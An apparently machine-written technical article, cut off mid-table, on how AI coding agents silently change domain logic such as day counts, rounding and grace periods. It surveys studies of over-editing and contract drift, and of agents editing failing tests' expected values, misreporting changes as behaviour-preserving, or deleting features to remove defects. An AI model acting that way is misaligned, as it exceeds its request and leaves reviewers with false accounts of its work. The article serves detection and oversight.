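# Detecting silent semantic drift when AI agents edit domain logic

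## What silent semantic drift is

Silent semantic drift is a change in what a program's domain logic does that nobody requested, that the available tests do not catch, and that the AI coding agent responsible does not report. In an AI coding agent, a large language model reads a code repository, edits files and runs commands to carry out a request in ordinary language. While adding a requested feature, the agent may also change how the program rounds money or counts days. The program still runs and its numbers still look plausible, so people may not notice the change until a customer disputes a bill months later, if they notice it at all.

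Domain logic is the part of a program that encodes the rules of the business or science it serves, such as those for computing interest, tax, dosages or eligibility. According to *AgenTest* (2026), a paper on finding business-rule errors in AI agents, these rules are found in the control flow, authorisation checks, validation conditions and data constraints of conventional software. They therefore look like any other code. A `<=` may implement a clause of a contract, and often the rule exists nowhere else in the repository. As a result, a patch can follow the prompt, match the local style and pass the tests, yet violate a domain rule that no one has written down, as Castle and Rubeck (2026) describe in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*.

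### Unit tests and the agent's loop

A unit test is a few lines of code that call one function with fixed inputs and compare the result with an expected value. Developers collect these tests into a suite and run it after every change. A passing test means only that the function returned the expected value for those inputs.

A coding agent works in a loop around the same suite. The model issues a command (find a file, open it, edit it, run the tests), reads the output and chooses the next command. When it stops, it submits a patch (the set of changed lines), usually with a written summary. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, for instance, gave four models a plain command line inside an isolated container and up to 250 steps per attempt. A passing test run often ends the loop. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend evolving programs, found that agents stop when their own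 tests pass, and that this is little indication of how the code will do on the hidden tests, which graders keep back to judge the result. The agent therefore gets no signal about whether its edit broke behaviour that no visible test exercises.

### An invented example: interest on late payments

Consider an invented function that computes the interest a customer owes on a late payment. Its rules are these:

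- The principal is a whole number of cents, and the yearly rate is a whole number of basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).
- Interest runs for the actual number of calendar days from the due date to the payment date, over a year of 365 days.
- The function rounds to the nearest cent and sends an exact half cent to the even neighbour, a convention known as "round half to even".
- A payment up to and including 5 days late costs nothing. From the sixth day, interest covers every day since the due date.
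- The function returns line amounts and a total, and the line amounts add up to the total.

Suppose an agent receives a request to add partial payments. A customer owes $10,000.00 at 7.30%, due on 31 January 2026, and pays $4,000.00 on 2 March and the other $6,000.00 on 31 March. The new code should charge $60.00 for 30 days on the full sum and $34.80 for 29 days on the remainder, a total of $94.80. The old function could not calculate this customer's charge, so there is no existing behavior to preserve in this case.

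The old function did return an answer for a customer who pays everything at once. That answer is protected behaviour, which is anything the program did before an edit that the request gave no permission to change. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict version of this idea to programs that must keep working after an upgrade of their programming language or database. The repaired program's output must satisfy the business requirement and, wherever the requirement constrains that output, equal the old program's output on the old system. The files it leaves behind must match as well. A function that returned the right interest but wrote a second entry to the ledger would fail.

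*Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026), a study of language models translating Python 2 code to Python 3, counts even a change of number type as drift. Dividing the integer 4 by the integer 2 gives the integer 2 in Python 2 but 2.0 in Python 3. Python treats the two as equal, but a caller that uses the result as a list index will break. Replacing the study's strict check, which distinguishes 2 from 2.0, with an ordinary equality check cut the measured drift by about a third. In the interest function, returning a total of 11800 cents as 118.0 dollars would be a change of this sort, and a caller that still read the result as cents would get a hundredth of the correct amount.

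An invariant is a statement that must hold on every run, such as the rule that the line amounts add up to the total. Invariants differ widely between fields. *FlyCatcher* (2026), which generates checks that run alongside a program, mentions in-order delivery of messages and correct session timeouts. An invariant can hold even when the answer is wrong. If every line amount is 3% too high and the total is their sum, the total is also 3% too high, but the rule still holds.

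In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. It may be an expected value in a unit test, the old version of the program, a general property, a written specification or a person. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) defines it as the expected result of a given test on a given version of the code. The paper deliberately leaves open how anyone arrives at that result and notes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. Many test-generation tools rely on what the paper calls the regression oracle, which treats the previous version as correct. This works for the customer who pays at once, but it cannot establish whether the $94.80 is right, and it accepts any bug in the old version as correct behavior.

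### Fifty-nine days or sixty

Take the customer who pays the whole $10,000.00 on 31 March 2026, having owed it since 31 January. February 2026 has 28 days, so the payment is 28 + 31 = 59 days late:

10,000.00 × 0.0730 × 59 / 365 = $118.00

Now suppose that the agent, while splitting the period at each partial payment, replaces the date subtraction with a helper that counts days by the US 30/360 convention. This treats every month as 30 days and every year as 360. It is a perfectly respectable convention. Rule G-33 of the MSRB, the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board, prescribes it for most calculations on US municipal bonds and gives the formula, in which Y, M and D stand for the year, month and day of the start date (1) and the end date (2):

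days = (Y2 − Y1) × 360 + (M2 − M1) × 30 + (D2 − D1)

If D2 is 31 and D1 is 30 or 31, D2 becomes 30. If D1 is 31, it becomes 30. Both adjustments apply here, so the count is 0 + 2 × 30 + 0 = 60 days, and the interest is 10,000.00 × 0.0730 × 60 / 360 = $121.67. The customer pays $3.67 too much, about 3% of the interest.

The function has one test. It charges $10,000.00 at 7.30% from 1 January 2026 to 1 January 2027 and expects $730.00.

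| Period | Actual days over 365 | US 30/360 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 to 1 January 2027 (the test) | 365 days, $730.00 | 360 days, $730.00 |
| 31 January to 31 March 2026 | 59 days, $118.00 | 60 days, $121.67 |

Both day-count conventions make this span exactly one year, so the test passes before and after the edit. A sensible person might well write this test first, because a full year's interest is principal times rate, which is easy to calculate mentally.

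People make this mistake too. In 1982 the MSRB answered a letter from a bank that had problems with municipal notes on which one party had used the wrong day count. The Board thought the parties to a trade should tell each other about any unusual day count when they make the trade.

The one-year test would also pass after either of two other changes to the function's rules. An agent could copy the MSRB's rule of rounding a final five up, which would turn a charge of exactly $1.005 (on $100.50, 50 days late) from $1.00 into $1.01. It could also change `<=` to `<` in the grace period, so that a customer who paid $10,000.00 exactly 5 days late would owe $10.00 instead of nothing.

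### The three conditions

More formally, let *f* be the old program, *g* the new one, and *P* the set of protected inputs. Silent semantic drift has occurred if *g*(*x*) differs from *f*(*x*) for some *x* in *P*, *g* passes every available test, and the agent does not report the difference. Each of these conditions (unrequested, uncaught, unreported) needs some interpretation.

Requests are short, so whether a change is unrequested depends on how broadly one reads them. Castle and Rubeck read them narrowly in their own workflow, where a correction that a responsible person has approved authorises the minimum general rule that the case requires, and no adjacent choices. On that reading, "add partial payments" permits a rule for splitting the period between payments but not a new way of counting days.

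Whether an edit counts as silent drift depends on the tests as well as the code. If the suite included a test for 31 January to 31 March, the same edit would fail at once. It therefore makes little sense to call a patch silent without saying which tests ran. An agent can also edit the tests, and if it overwrites the expected value in a failing test, the change is no longer caught.

A reviewer who reads "cleaner date handling" in a summary won't learn that some customers will pay 3% more interest. A summary that wrongly says the behaviour is unchanged is no better. When Reddy and colleagues asked models whether a translation preserved the original's behaviour, one model correctly explained that Python 2 and Python 3 divide integers differently, but still concluded that the behaviour was the same because the code used the same division sign.

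### Neighbouring cases

A failed fix gets the requested behaviour wrong. The faulty helper from the example would also do this, because under 30/360 the customer who pays in two parts is charged for 32 days and then 29, and owes $100.17 instead of $94.80. The $121.67 is drift because it affects a customer whom the request did not concern. One line of code can cause both errors, and a test of the new feature may expose only the failed fix.

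A requested change alters old behaviour with permission. If the request had said "move all contracts to 30/360", $121.67 would be right and the old $118.00 would be wrong. The two versions of the program would be the same whether or not the change was requested, so comparing their outputs cannot show whether it was. *Testora* (2025) is a tool that looks for behavioural differences introduced by a pull request (a set of changes a developer submits for review). It uses the text accompanying the change as evidence of intent.

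Refactoring, which restructures code without changing its behaviour, can produce an enormous patch with no drift, while an accidental change from `<=` to `<` introduces drift with a single character. Researchers use the term over-editing for changing more code than the request needs. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) describe a bug that needed a one-line correction, for which GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines of validation, type conversion and resampling. Both versions pass the task's five tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) points out that larger patches are more likely to carry unintended changes, but small patches can carry them too. Patch size also seems to mislead automated test writers. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), large rewrites with no effect on behaviour disturbed the tests that models generated,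 and small edits with a large effect often went unnoticed.

The accidental repair of an old bug is the awkward case, since it too can be unrequested, uncaught and unreported. In an example from Harman and colleagues, a new product record should start with an empty list of supplier locations, and a unit test checks this with the Python expression `not locs`. The expression is true for an empty list, but also for `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. The test therefore passes before and after an edit that happens to replace a wrong initial `None` with an empty list, which fixes a bug. It also passes before and after the reverse edit, which introduces one.

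The rule that the list should start empty distinguishes the two, and it can't be inferred from either version of the code. A change that improves one thing can still cause harm. Chen and colleagues describe a Python upgrade that makes the built-in `sum()` more accurate, so that its result no longer matches the totals stored in a ledger. It seems best to treat an accidental repair as suspected drift until someone with authority over the rule has accepted it.

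### Other names for overlapping things

"Silent semantic drift" is not a standard term. The established word in software engineering is "regression", which *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026) defines as unintended behavioural change introduced by a code change. This includes obvious failures, such as a broken test or a crash. Zhu and colleagues use "contract drift" for oversized repairs that pass the tests but change a function's outputs, its side effects or the data passed to it. Reddy and colleagues use "silent behavioral drift" for modernised code that runs but silently behaves differently from the old code on some inputs. Both terms are close to silent semantic drift, but neither definition depends on whether the agent mentioned the change.

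Mehta uses "silent semantic failure" for a task on which an agent submits a patch in all five attempts and every patch fails the project's tests. This is less similar to silent semantic drift than the name suggests. The failure is silent only if someone checks whether patches are submitted without running those tests, and most cases are repeated misreadings of a bug report. Chen and colleagues call a change "silent" when every call succeeds but the result differs, and the changes they describe come from the upgraded platform. They call a wrong repair that passes their release check a "false acceptance".

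Other papers use these terms more broadly. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses "silent failure" for security flaws in agents' code, including an insecure default that the agent left unchanged. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) applies "drift" to differences in the inputs a function accepts and the errors it raises, most of which remained after the next pull request. A percentage published under any of these terms may include failed fixes, security gaps or harmless differences alongside changes to protected behaviour, so it cannot be read directly as a rate of silent semantic drift.

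## What agents change without being asked, and how often

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often coding agents change business rules, units or date conventions in everyday edits. Researchers have instead counted related changes, such as repairs that alter a function's output, unneeded blocks of code in fixes, and edits to code that was already correct. Some of these counts come close to measuring silent semantic drift, while others mainly help explain it.

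### Six kinds of drift in code

A threshold can drift while an agent tidies the code around it. In an invented variant of the late-payment function, each contract may set its own grace period, and five days is the default:

```python
grace = 5 if contract.grace_days is None else contract.grace_days  # before
grace = contract.grace_days or 5                                   # after
```

The new line is shorter and looks equivalent, but it gives a five-day grace period to contracts that allow none, because Python treats 0 as false. A customer on such a contract who pays $10,000.00 three days late owed $6.00 before the edit and now owes nothing. The edit doesn't affect any other contracts.

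People tend to notice a unit error when it makes an amount 100 times too large, but confusing two units of similar size is harder to spot. In another invented example, a freight program charges $50 per US short ton, which is 2,000 pounds. An agent replaces `weight_lb / 2000` with `to_tonnes(weight_lb)`, an existing project helper that returns metric tonnes. The charge for 22,000 pounds falls from $550.00 to $498.95, which still looks like a normal freight bill.

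A scale can also change without any edit to the line that uses it. Chen and colleagues describe uploads whose chunk size depends on `Buffer.poolSize`, a Node.js setting that is eight times as large in a newer version. An agent that upgrades Node.js but leaves the line that sets the chunk size alone changes how the program splits every upload.

Some date conventions give different answers on only a few days a year. Here is an invented rule that gives customers until the same clock time on the next day to cancel an order, before and after an agent switches the program to UTC, the world's reference time:

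```python
deadline = placed_at + timedelta(days=1)                  # before
deadline = placed_at.astimezone(UTC) + timedelta(days=1)  # after
```

In Python, the first line keeps the local clock time and the second adds 24 hours of elapsed time. If a customer in New York orders at 17:00 on 7 March 2026, the next day's deadline moves from 17:00 to 18:00, because clocks there skip an hour that night. A customer who cancels at 17:30 that day used to be late and is now on time. When the clocks go back in autumn, the deadline comes an hour early.

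A rounding change can break an invariant as well. An invented invoice has three items at $4.00 each and a tax of 8.35%, so the tax on each item is 33.4 cents:

```python
total_tax = sum(round(t) for t in item_taxes)  # before: 33 + 33 + 33 = 99 cents
total_tax = round(sum(item_taxes))             # after: 100.2 becomes 100 cents
```

Both are reasonable ways to compute a tax, and the agent's version is arguably more accurate. The customer pays one cent more, and the invoice now lists three taxes of 33 cents above a total of $1.00. An accounting program that requires the lines to add up to the total will reject the invoice.

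Zhu and colleagues document a case in which GPT-5.5 broke a rule about the format of a whole file while repairing a function. The function measured a computer's processor usage and wrote each measurement on its own line. GPT-5.5 fixed the bugs but also made the function collect the measurements and write them as a single JSON list. The tests passed, although a program that reads the file one line at a time would no longer find one record per line.

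Changes to error behaviour are perhaps the easiest to overlook, because they appear only when the input is already wrong. According to *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, agents add checks that reject inputs, or return a default value where a human's code would raise an error. In Python, `customer.rate` stops the program if the customer has no rate, while `getattr(customer, "rate", None)` returns an empty value and lets the program continue. If later code treats the missing rate as zero, the customer pays no interest and nobody sees an error message.

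### Contract drift in small repairs

Zhu and colleagues tested how much models change beyond what a bug fix requires. They took 400 Python functions, averaging about ten lines, from a collection of programming tasks called BigCodeBench and put one or two small bugs into each, such as a `<` in place of a `<=`. They then gave a model the task description and the broken function, with the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." Reversing the planted bugs is always enough to repair the function, so the researchers knew the smallest correct repair. For half of the tasks, that repair changes a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark).

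The researchers measured an edit by counting the tokens that must change to turn one version into another and dividing by the length of the longer version. If *C* is the broken function, *G* the smallest repair and *M* the model's repair, the excess is

E(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

where *d* is that distance. An excess of 0.5 means that the model changed about half of the function beyond what the bug required.

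To see what the extra edits did, the team expanded the set to 2,000 broken functions and had five frontier models repair all of them. GPT-5.5 then labelled the repairs without knowing which model had written them. Of the 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, it labelled 34.7% as contract drift, such as a changed output or side effect. This is a share of the most heavily over-edited repairs, not of all repairs. A second round of labelling covered every repair that passed the tests:

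| Excess edit size | Passing repairs | Share with contract drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 2,644 | 1.6% |
| Above 0, up to 0.1 | 1,432 | 17.9% |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.3 | 2,083 | 29.3% |
| Above 0.3, below 0.5 | 1,506 | 32.9% |
| 0.5 or more | 530 | 36.4% |

These shares average just under 20% when weighted by the number of repairs. Nearly nine in ten of the repairs with contract drift have an excess below 0.5, because smaller edits are much more common. A reviewer who looked closely only at bloated patches would miss most of the repairs with drift.

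The 20% figure depends on a rather uncertain label. When five models labelled the same 500 repairs, they agreed less about contract drift than about any other category, with a kappa of 0.40 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The label also covers both harmless changes to the output and changes that would break a caller. The repairs were to isolated functions with no surrounding repository, so the result may not apply to an agent that can see what calls the code it edits.

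Edits became smaller when the researchers added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request. The average excess across 50 model settings fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. GPT-5.5's excess at its highest reasoning setting fell from 0.299 to 0.159. Claude Opus 4.7 made small edits with or without the instruction (0.056 and 0.070, both without extended reasoning).

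Contract drift was not counted under the new instruction. The instruction probably reduces it, since drift was rarer in smaller edits, but it may work less well for agents in real projects. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* cites a study of whole repositories in which similar prompts barely helped.

### Unneeded code in repository patches

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* examines 7,660 successful patches that 18 models wrote through GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Of these, 6,728 solve tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, and the rest solve longer tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE. Nobody knows the smallest correct patch for such tasks, so the researchers used a revert-and-retest method:

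1. Split the patch into units, each a block of neighbouring changed lines.
2. Undo one unit and leave the rest of the patch in place.
3. Run the task's tests again. If they fail, the patch needs the unit. If they still pass, the unit is "unneeded".
4. For each unneeded unit of code, run short scripts that call the affected code with and without the unit, and compare what they print.

On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code units in a patch were unneeded, and 89% of the unneeded units that the researchers could probe changed behaviour. The average understates the excess because a patch with only one unit always needs it. Across all patches that the researchers could compare with the developer's patch, 3,753 of 14,591 units in total (26%) were unneeded.

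It would be wrong to read either percentage as a drift rate. Tests often fail to exercise part of a legitimate fix, so the share of unneeded units is an upper limit on the real excess. To separate the two, the researchers ran the same scripts on the patch that the project's own developer had written for the issue:

| On inputs where the unit made a difference, the developer's patch behaved | Unneeded units | Share |
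|---|---|---|
| like the agent's full patch | 1,263 | 35.5% |
| like the agent's patch without the unit | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| sometimes like one, sometimes like the other | 133 | 3.7% |
| like neither | 169 | 4.7% |
| (the unit made no difference on any script) | 408 | 11.5% |

The 1,263 units in the first row seem to be parts of the fix that the tests did not cover. The 1,586 in the second row are probably the closest yet to a count of unrequested, uncaught changes by working agents. That is about one for every four patches, although a single patch can contain several.

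This count still can't be read as a rate of silent semantic drift, for three reasons. The study did not check whether the agents disclosed the changes. The issue may have permitted a change even if the developer did not make it. And SWE-bench Verified consists of open-source Python projects, such as a web framework and a plotting library, which contain few rules about tax or interest. The count is also somewhat uncertain because GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the scripts. When two models assessed the same 388 units, GPT-6.1 Sol found changed behaviour in 89% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 81%.

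On the basic measure, agents' patches contained no more unneeded code than developers' patches. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code units in agents' patches were unneeded, compared with 14% in developers', and on DeepSWE both were at about 20%. When the researchers reclassified a unit as needed if it made the same behavioural change as the developer's patch, the shares became 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers. But this measure favours developers, because every behavioural change in a developer's patch automatically matches that patch. If every behavioural change counts as needed, the shares are 2.2% for agents and 3% for developers.

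Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded units during steps that wrote the fix, and only 154 units while exploring or debugging. The amount of unneeded code also varied between models with similar success rates. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of the tasks and left 0.34 unneeded units per task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% and left 1.23.

Two further results suggest why such code gets past checks. The researchers planted small faults (mutants) in the patched programs, and the tests that agents had added caught 73.2% of those in needed code but only 31.2% of those in unneeded code. The researchers also asked each model to justify every block of its own patch. By the stricter measure, the models dropped only 35.5% of the unneeded units, so asking an agent to audit itself would leave most of them in place.

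Some unrequested edits only restructure the code. In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for unrequested refactorings in 3,691 patches for Java issues. They found at least one in 21.43% of agents' patches and 36.72% of developers' patches, with averages of 0.66 and 1.75 refactorings per patch, respectively. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

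Some pull requests go far beyond these averages. In one from the study, the task was to remove three lines of unused code, and the agent changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. In another, the agent only had to raise a time limit in an unreliable test, but it added so much defensive code that the maintainers told it to keep its changes to a minimum. These figures count changes that could cause drift, not drift itself, but language models do sometimes make refactoring mistakes that tests miss.

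### Wrong repairs after an upgrade

Upgrades are easier to study because running the old program on the old system gives the right answers. Chen and colleagues wrote 73 small tasks around 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database SQLite. Some changes cause an obvious error. Others silently alter what a program does. For example, a priority level that used to print as `Priority.HIGH` now prints as `3`. In the main experiments, the models repaired each program by choosing among prepared code fragments, and the researchers tested the result on hidden inputs.

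In 22 of 456 attempts (5%), GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, made a wrong repair that passed a release check on typical inputs. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 98 of 456 attempts (21%). Adding one input that exercised the change described in the release notes reduced these counts to 7 and 24. The researchers also ran every possible combination of fragments for the 52 affected tasks in their test set. Of the wrong repairs, 41% passed the check on typical inputs, and the extra input cut this to 6.5%. Quiet changes, which cause no errors, were harder to catch. With typical inputs alone, 57% of wrong repairs passed, compared with 30% for changes that cause errors.

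These percentages depend on which fragments the models were offered. In a follow-up experiment, the models wrote whole programs instead. The stronger model, GPT-5.6-luna, made few mistakes, but they were harder to detect than those of gpt-oss-20b. Among the wrong programs that ran cleanly on the typical input, the extra input cut the share that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna.

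The study also suggests that models have trouble telling which old behaviour is still binding. A separate copy of GPT-5.6-luna wrote 176 test inputs from the release notes and flagged 35 for which it judged the old output was no longer required. The flagged inputs were disproportionately those that exposed the change. Wrong repairs passed 7.0% of the time with all the inputs in use and 15.7% of the time without the flagged ones. An agent that makes the same misjudgement during an edit would treat protected behaviour as free to change.

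### Missing rules and misleading names

One explanation for drift is that the agent has no way of knowing the rule. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects and asked three Claude models to review and repair them, five times each. Some defects were visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. Each model repaired these in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. Other defects broke an architectural rule, such as one governing which parts of the program may use which others. The models repaired these in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs, but in 35 to 45 when an outside checker reported where the violation was and what a repair had to achieve.

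This result fits the explanation that agents introduce violations because they lack information, but supports it only indirectly, since the experiment tested whether agents repair violations. It also doesn't isolate the effect of missing information, because the checker supplied the location of each defect as well as the rule, and some projects already had instruction files that stated some of the relevant rules. The agents could not compile code or run tests, and Wynter's company sells the checker. The experiment also tested architectural rules rather than business rules, although both can be invisible in the code.

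Sometimes the repository describes a rule incorrectly. A stale comment in the interest function might say that payments "fewer than 5 days late" are free, while the code correctly uses `<=`. An agent that followed the comment would change `<=` to `<`.

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle code that contradicts its names and comments. They wrote 45 short Python snippets whose names and comments matched the code, then made two conflicting variants of each. One changed the wording, for example from "even" to "odd", and the other changed the code. Four models predicted what each snippet would return. Their accuracy was on average 39.7 percentage points lower on the conflicting variants, and many of the wrong answers matched what the misleading words implied.

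The models made the same mistake when they wrote unit tests. Between 18% and 42% of their assertions on conflicting snippets checked for the result that the misleading cue suggested. Up to 15% used inputs for which both readings gave the same answer, so the test passed without revealing the conflict. The researchers also copied internal activations from a model's run on one version into its run on the other. This could shift the answer, and the effect began at the changed word or piece of code, which is good evidence that the conflict caused the errors.

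We can probably infer little about current agents from the size of the effect. All four models were small (7 or 8 billion parameters), and the researchers kept only snippets that misled at least one of them. The models could not run the code and were not editing it. The study does establish a plausible mechanism.

### Defensive code and needless fixes

The best-documented unrequested change is adding code to handle situations the request did not mention. Zhu and colleagues found this "defensive generalization" in 64.2% of their 530 most over-edited repairs, more than any other pattern. In one case, a function needed a small fix to accept non-empty numeric strings. GPT-5.5 also made it parse JSON, accept lists and single values, and report errors differently. Each addition changes the function's result for some inputs, even if it seems helpful.

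Training seems to be part of the reason. The same team used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to repair functions. On kinds of bugs that were not in the training data, its average excess was 0.189 when it was rewarded only for passing the tests, and 0.050 when it was also penalized for unnecessary edits. Slightly more of its repairs passed with the penalty. At least in a small model, developers can train away much of the unnecessary editing without making the repairs less reliable. The experiment does not show how this behavior arose in larger commercial models.

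Some evidence suggests that such changes cause trouble later. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* reports an experiment that removed function bodies from real projects and had agents rewrite them until the existing tests passed. An agent then attempted a further issue twice, once on the rewritten code and once on the original human code. In 405 usable cases, only one of the two attempts succeeded. Among these, the odds that the attempt on human code was the successful one were 1.83 times as high when the rewrite had changed input checks or error handling (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

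This is an association, and the statistical model explained little of the overall variation. A language model that examined the failures attributed about a fifth of them to the changed checks or error handling. The next patch left the difference in place in 85.9% of cases, so differences could accumulate over a chain of requests. But the agents wrote these functions from scratch, and an agent that can see the old function may keep more of its behaviour.

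A related explanation is that agents tend to edit code even when it needs no change. Mehta tested this by applying the correct fix to a project before giving the agent the original bug report. Each of four models had five attempts at ten tasks. They submitted an edit in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the model. GPT-5 did best, leaving the code unchanged in 40% of its runs. However, the prompt invited a fix, and Mehta counted any non-empty patch as an edit, so a patch that only added a test would count.

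Wynter gave newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1) five pull requests that contained no defects, and used a stricter count that excluded changes to tests or comments. Working alone, the models still usually changed the code. When the checker reported nothing to fix, they made no code edits, so the tendency to make unneeded edits depends heavily on what the agent is told to look for. In 44 of 125 runs on defective pull requests, Fable 5.1, working alone, eliminated the defect by removing the new feature, typically by deleting the file that contained it.

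Running an agent several times will not necessarily expose a mistake. In Mehta's main experiment, GPT-5 had silent semantic failures on 19 of 50 tasks, submitting a wrong patch in all five attempts. Llama 4 did so on 33 tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 4. The five wrong patches for a task were similar but not identical. Mehta used patches for unrelated tasks as the baseline, which exaggerates the similarity, because any two fixes for one bug are likely to touch the same code. But the wrong patches were also more alike than patches for tasks on which a model only sometimes submitted anything.

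One of these tasks concerned astropy, an astronomy library that silently converted a certain kind of table column. The correct fix removed the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept it and added a warning that the behaviour would change in future. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way. The agents failed to make a requested change, which is not drift, but the case shows that agreement between runs is poor evidence that an agent understood a rule.

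Mehta also tried to prevent such misreadings with extra instructions. When the agents were asked to state their interpretation before editing, Claude's success rate stayed at about 65% and GPT-5's rose only from 44.4% to 46.0%. When GPT-5 was asked to write a failing test first, its rate was 44.0%. These instructions targeted misunderstood bug reports, so the results do not contradict the finding that asking a model to preserve code makes its edits smaller.

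### Dates and times

There is little direct evidence that mistakes in calendar arithmetic cause drift in date rules, though they are an obvious possible cause. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduces CivilTime-Bench, a set of questions about daylight saving time, time zones, week numbers and business days. A model must know, for example, that one minute after 1:59 a.m. can be 3:00 a.m. On 500 questions in everyday language, GPT-5-nano answered 73.2% exactly right and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%. Open models that produced usable answers scored between 10.2% and 28.0%.

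Some of these errors were in format. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 28.0% on the same questions at first and 45.0% when the prompt specified the answer format and the relevant time conventions. On a larger set of computer-generated questions, the same prompt lowered its score from 40.8% to 35.8%.

All the models were small or low-cost, and they had to answer in text. A coding agent can run a date library and check the result, so its arithmetic should be much better than these scores suggest. But a library can't determine which convention applies. In the interest example, the 30/360 helper counts its 60 days correctly, and both cancellation deadlines come from correct Python arithmetic.

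## Recording what must stay the same before the edit

If a day-count convention exists only as an unexplained 365 in the code, nobody can check whether an edit preserved it. Before the agent starts, someone needs to find the rules the edit could change and write them down in a form that a person can confirm and a test can check. The result is a rule sheet, a short table that pairs each rule with a worked case. A language model can do much of the searching, but someone with authority over the rules has to decide which ones are right.

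### Finding the rules

The search begins with the functions that the request will change and follows calls in both directions. It also follows shared data, because two functions can depend on each other without either calling the other. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that had to register a language model in a shared directory, where later stages of the program looked it up. An agent that wrote this function left out the registration. Its code ran without error, but the later stages would have silently used a default model. For the interest function, the search might reach the invoice printer, the ledger export and the code that converts payment times to dates.

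Explicit rules appear in the code as conditions, formulas or constants, and ordinary program analysis finds many of them. *From Code to Requirements* (Agrawal, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the consultancy Cognizant that searches code for conditions, validation checks and threshold values. It records the location of each one before a language model translates it into plain English. The system must consult at least two independent sources, such as the code and a test, before accepting a finding. It extracted 1,612 rules from 14 services in one company's Java software. It can miss behaviour determined only at run time and rules outside the application code, such as those in database procedures.

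Implicit rules come from a default value, an exception handler, an exemption or the way several modules interact. *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) describes a translated telecom program that compiled correctly but had lost an exemption for suspended accounts. The exemption had been in use for fifteen years.

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) gives a better idea of where such rules are easy to miss. Claude Code moved 12 features of a shopping mall management system from Visual Basic 6 to C#, and the engineer who maintains the system checked the result against 160 rules in the old code. The new code preserved 69% of them, but only 42% in the two most complex features. Of the 100 rules and database operations that the agent failed to reproduce, most were missing and only six were implemented incorrectly.

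One missing rule, a filter that kept invalid records out of a list of brands, was in the code for a screen rather than the main code for brands. Three mid-sized features with their rules concentrated in the main code scored between 92% and 95% on business rules, while one with rules scattered through its screen code scored 50%. So it makes sense to search screens, query filters and configuration settings as carefully as the function named in the request.

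Every quantity in a rule needs a unit, and a rate also needs a period. Dates need a time zone and a way of counting days. Amounts need a rounding rule and the point in the calculation where it applies. For a threshold, the sheet should give the result when the value equals the threshold.

A good worked case gives a different answer when the code contains a likely mistake. The two day counts give different results for the period from 31 January to 31 March, but the same result for the full year used in the interest function's only test.

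### Confirming the rules with an expert

Language models tend to add to the rules they extract. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, studied a system at the Japanese company GA technologies that turns developers' comments on past code changes into rules for later reviews. They examined 56 clauses from 12 of these rules that the system later cited as reasons. Developers had explicitly stated only 2 of the clauses in their original comments. Another 38 added conditions or steps to something a developer had written, and 16 had no identifiable source.

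In one case, a developer asked for a minimum and maximum number of IDs in a list. The extracted rule added an explanation about the resources needed to process unlimited items. Two months later, the system cited that explanation when it flagged a notification inside a loop in a different change.

Additions can be useful. A model fully identified all 10 constructed problems when the researchers gave it the extracted rules, and 8 of the 10 when they gave it the original comments, although the difference is too small to mean much. The 12 rules were not a representative sample, and a model did the clause-by-clause coding. But an invented condition in a rule about tax or interest would change policy, so the expert should see each extracted rule next to its source.

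Agrawal and colleagues budget one hour of human review per service, or about half a minute per rule at their average of 115 rules. Their system resolves some conflicts itself and presents each of the others to a person as a single question, with the evidence for both sides. For the interest function with a stale comment, an expert could answer this question without reading any code: "The comment waives interest on payments fewer than 5 days late, but the code also waives it on day 5. Does a customer who pays exactly 5 days late owe interest?"

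### A rule sheet for the interest function

The last step is to mark what the request may change. Suppose the billing program converts each payment time to a New York date before calling the interest function. The sheet for the request to add partial payments could look like this. Unless a case gives another amount, the customer owes $10,000.00 at 7.30%, due on 31 January 2026.

| Rule | Worked case | May the request change it? |
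|---|---|---|
| Units: amounts in whole cents, yearly rate in basis points | 1,000,000 and 730 mean $10,000.00 at 7.30% | No |
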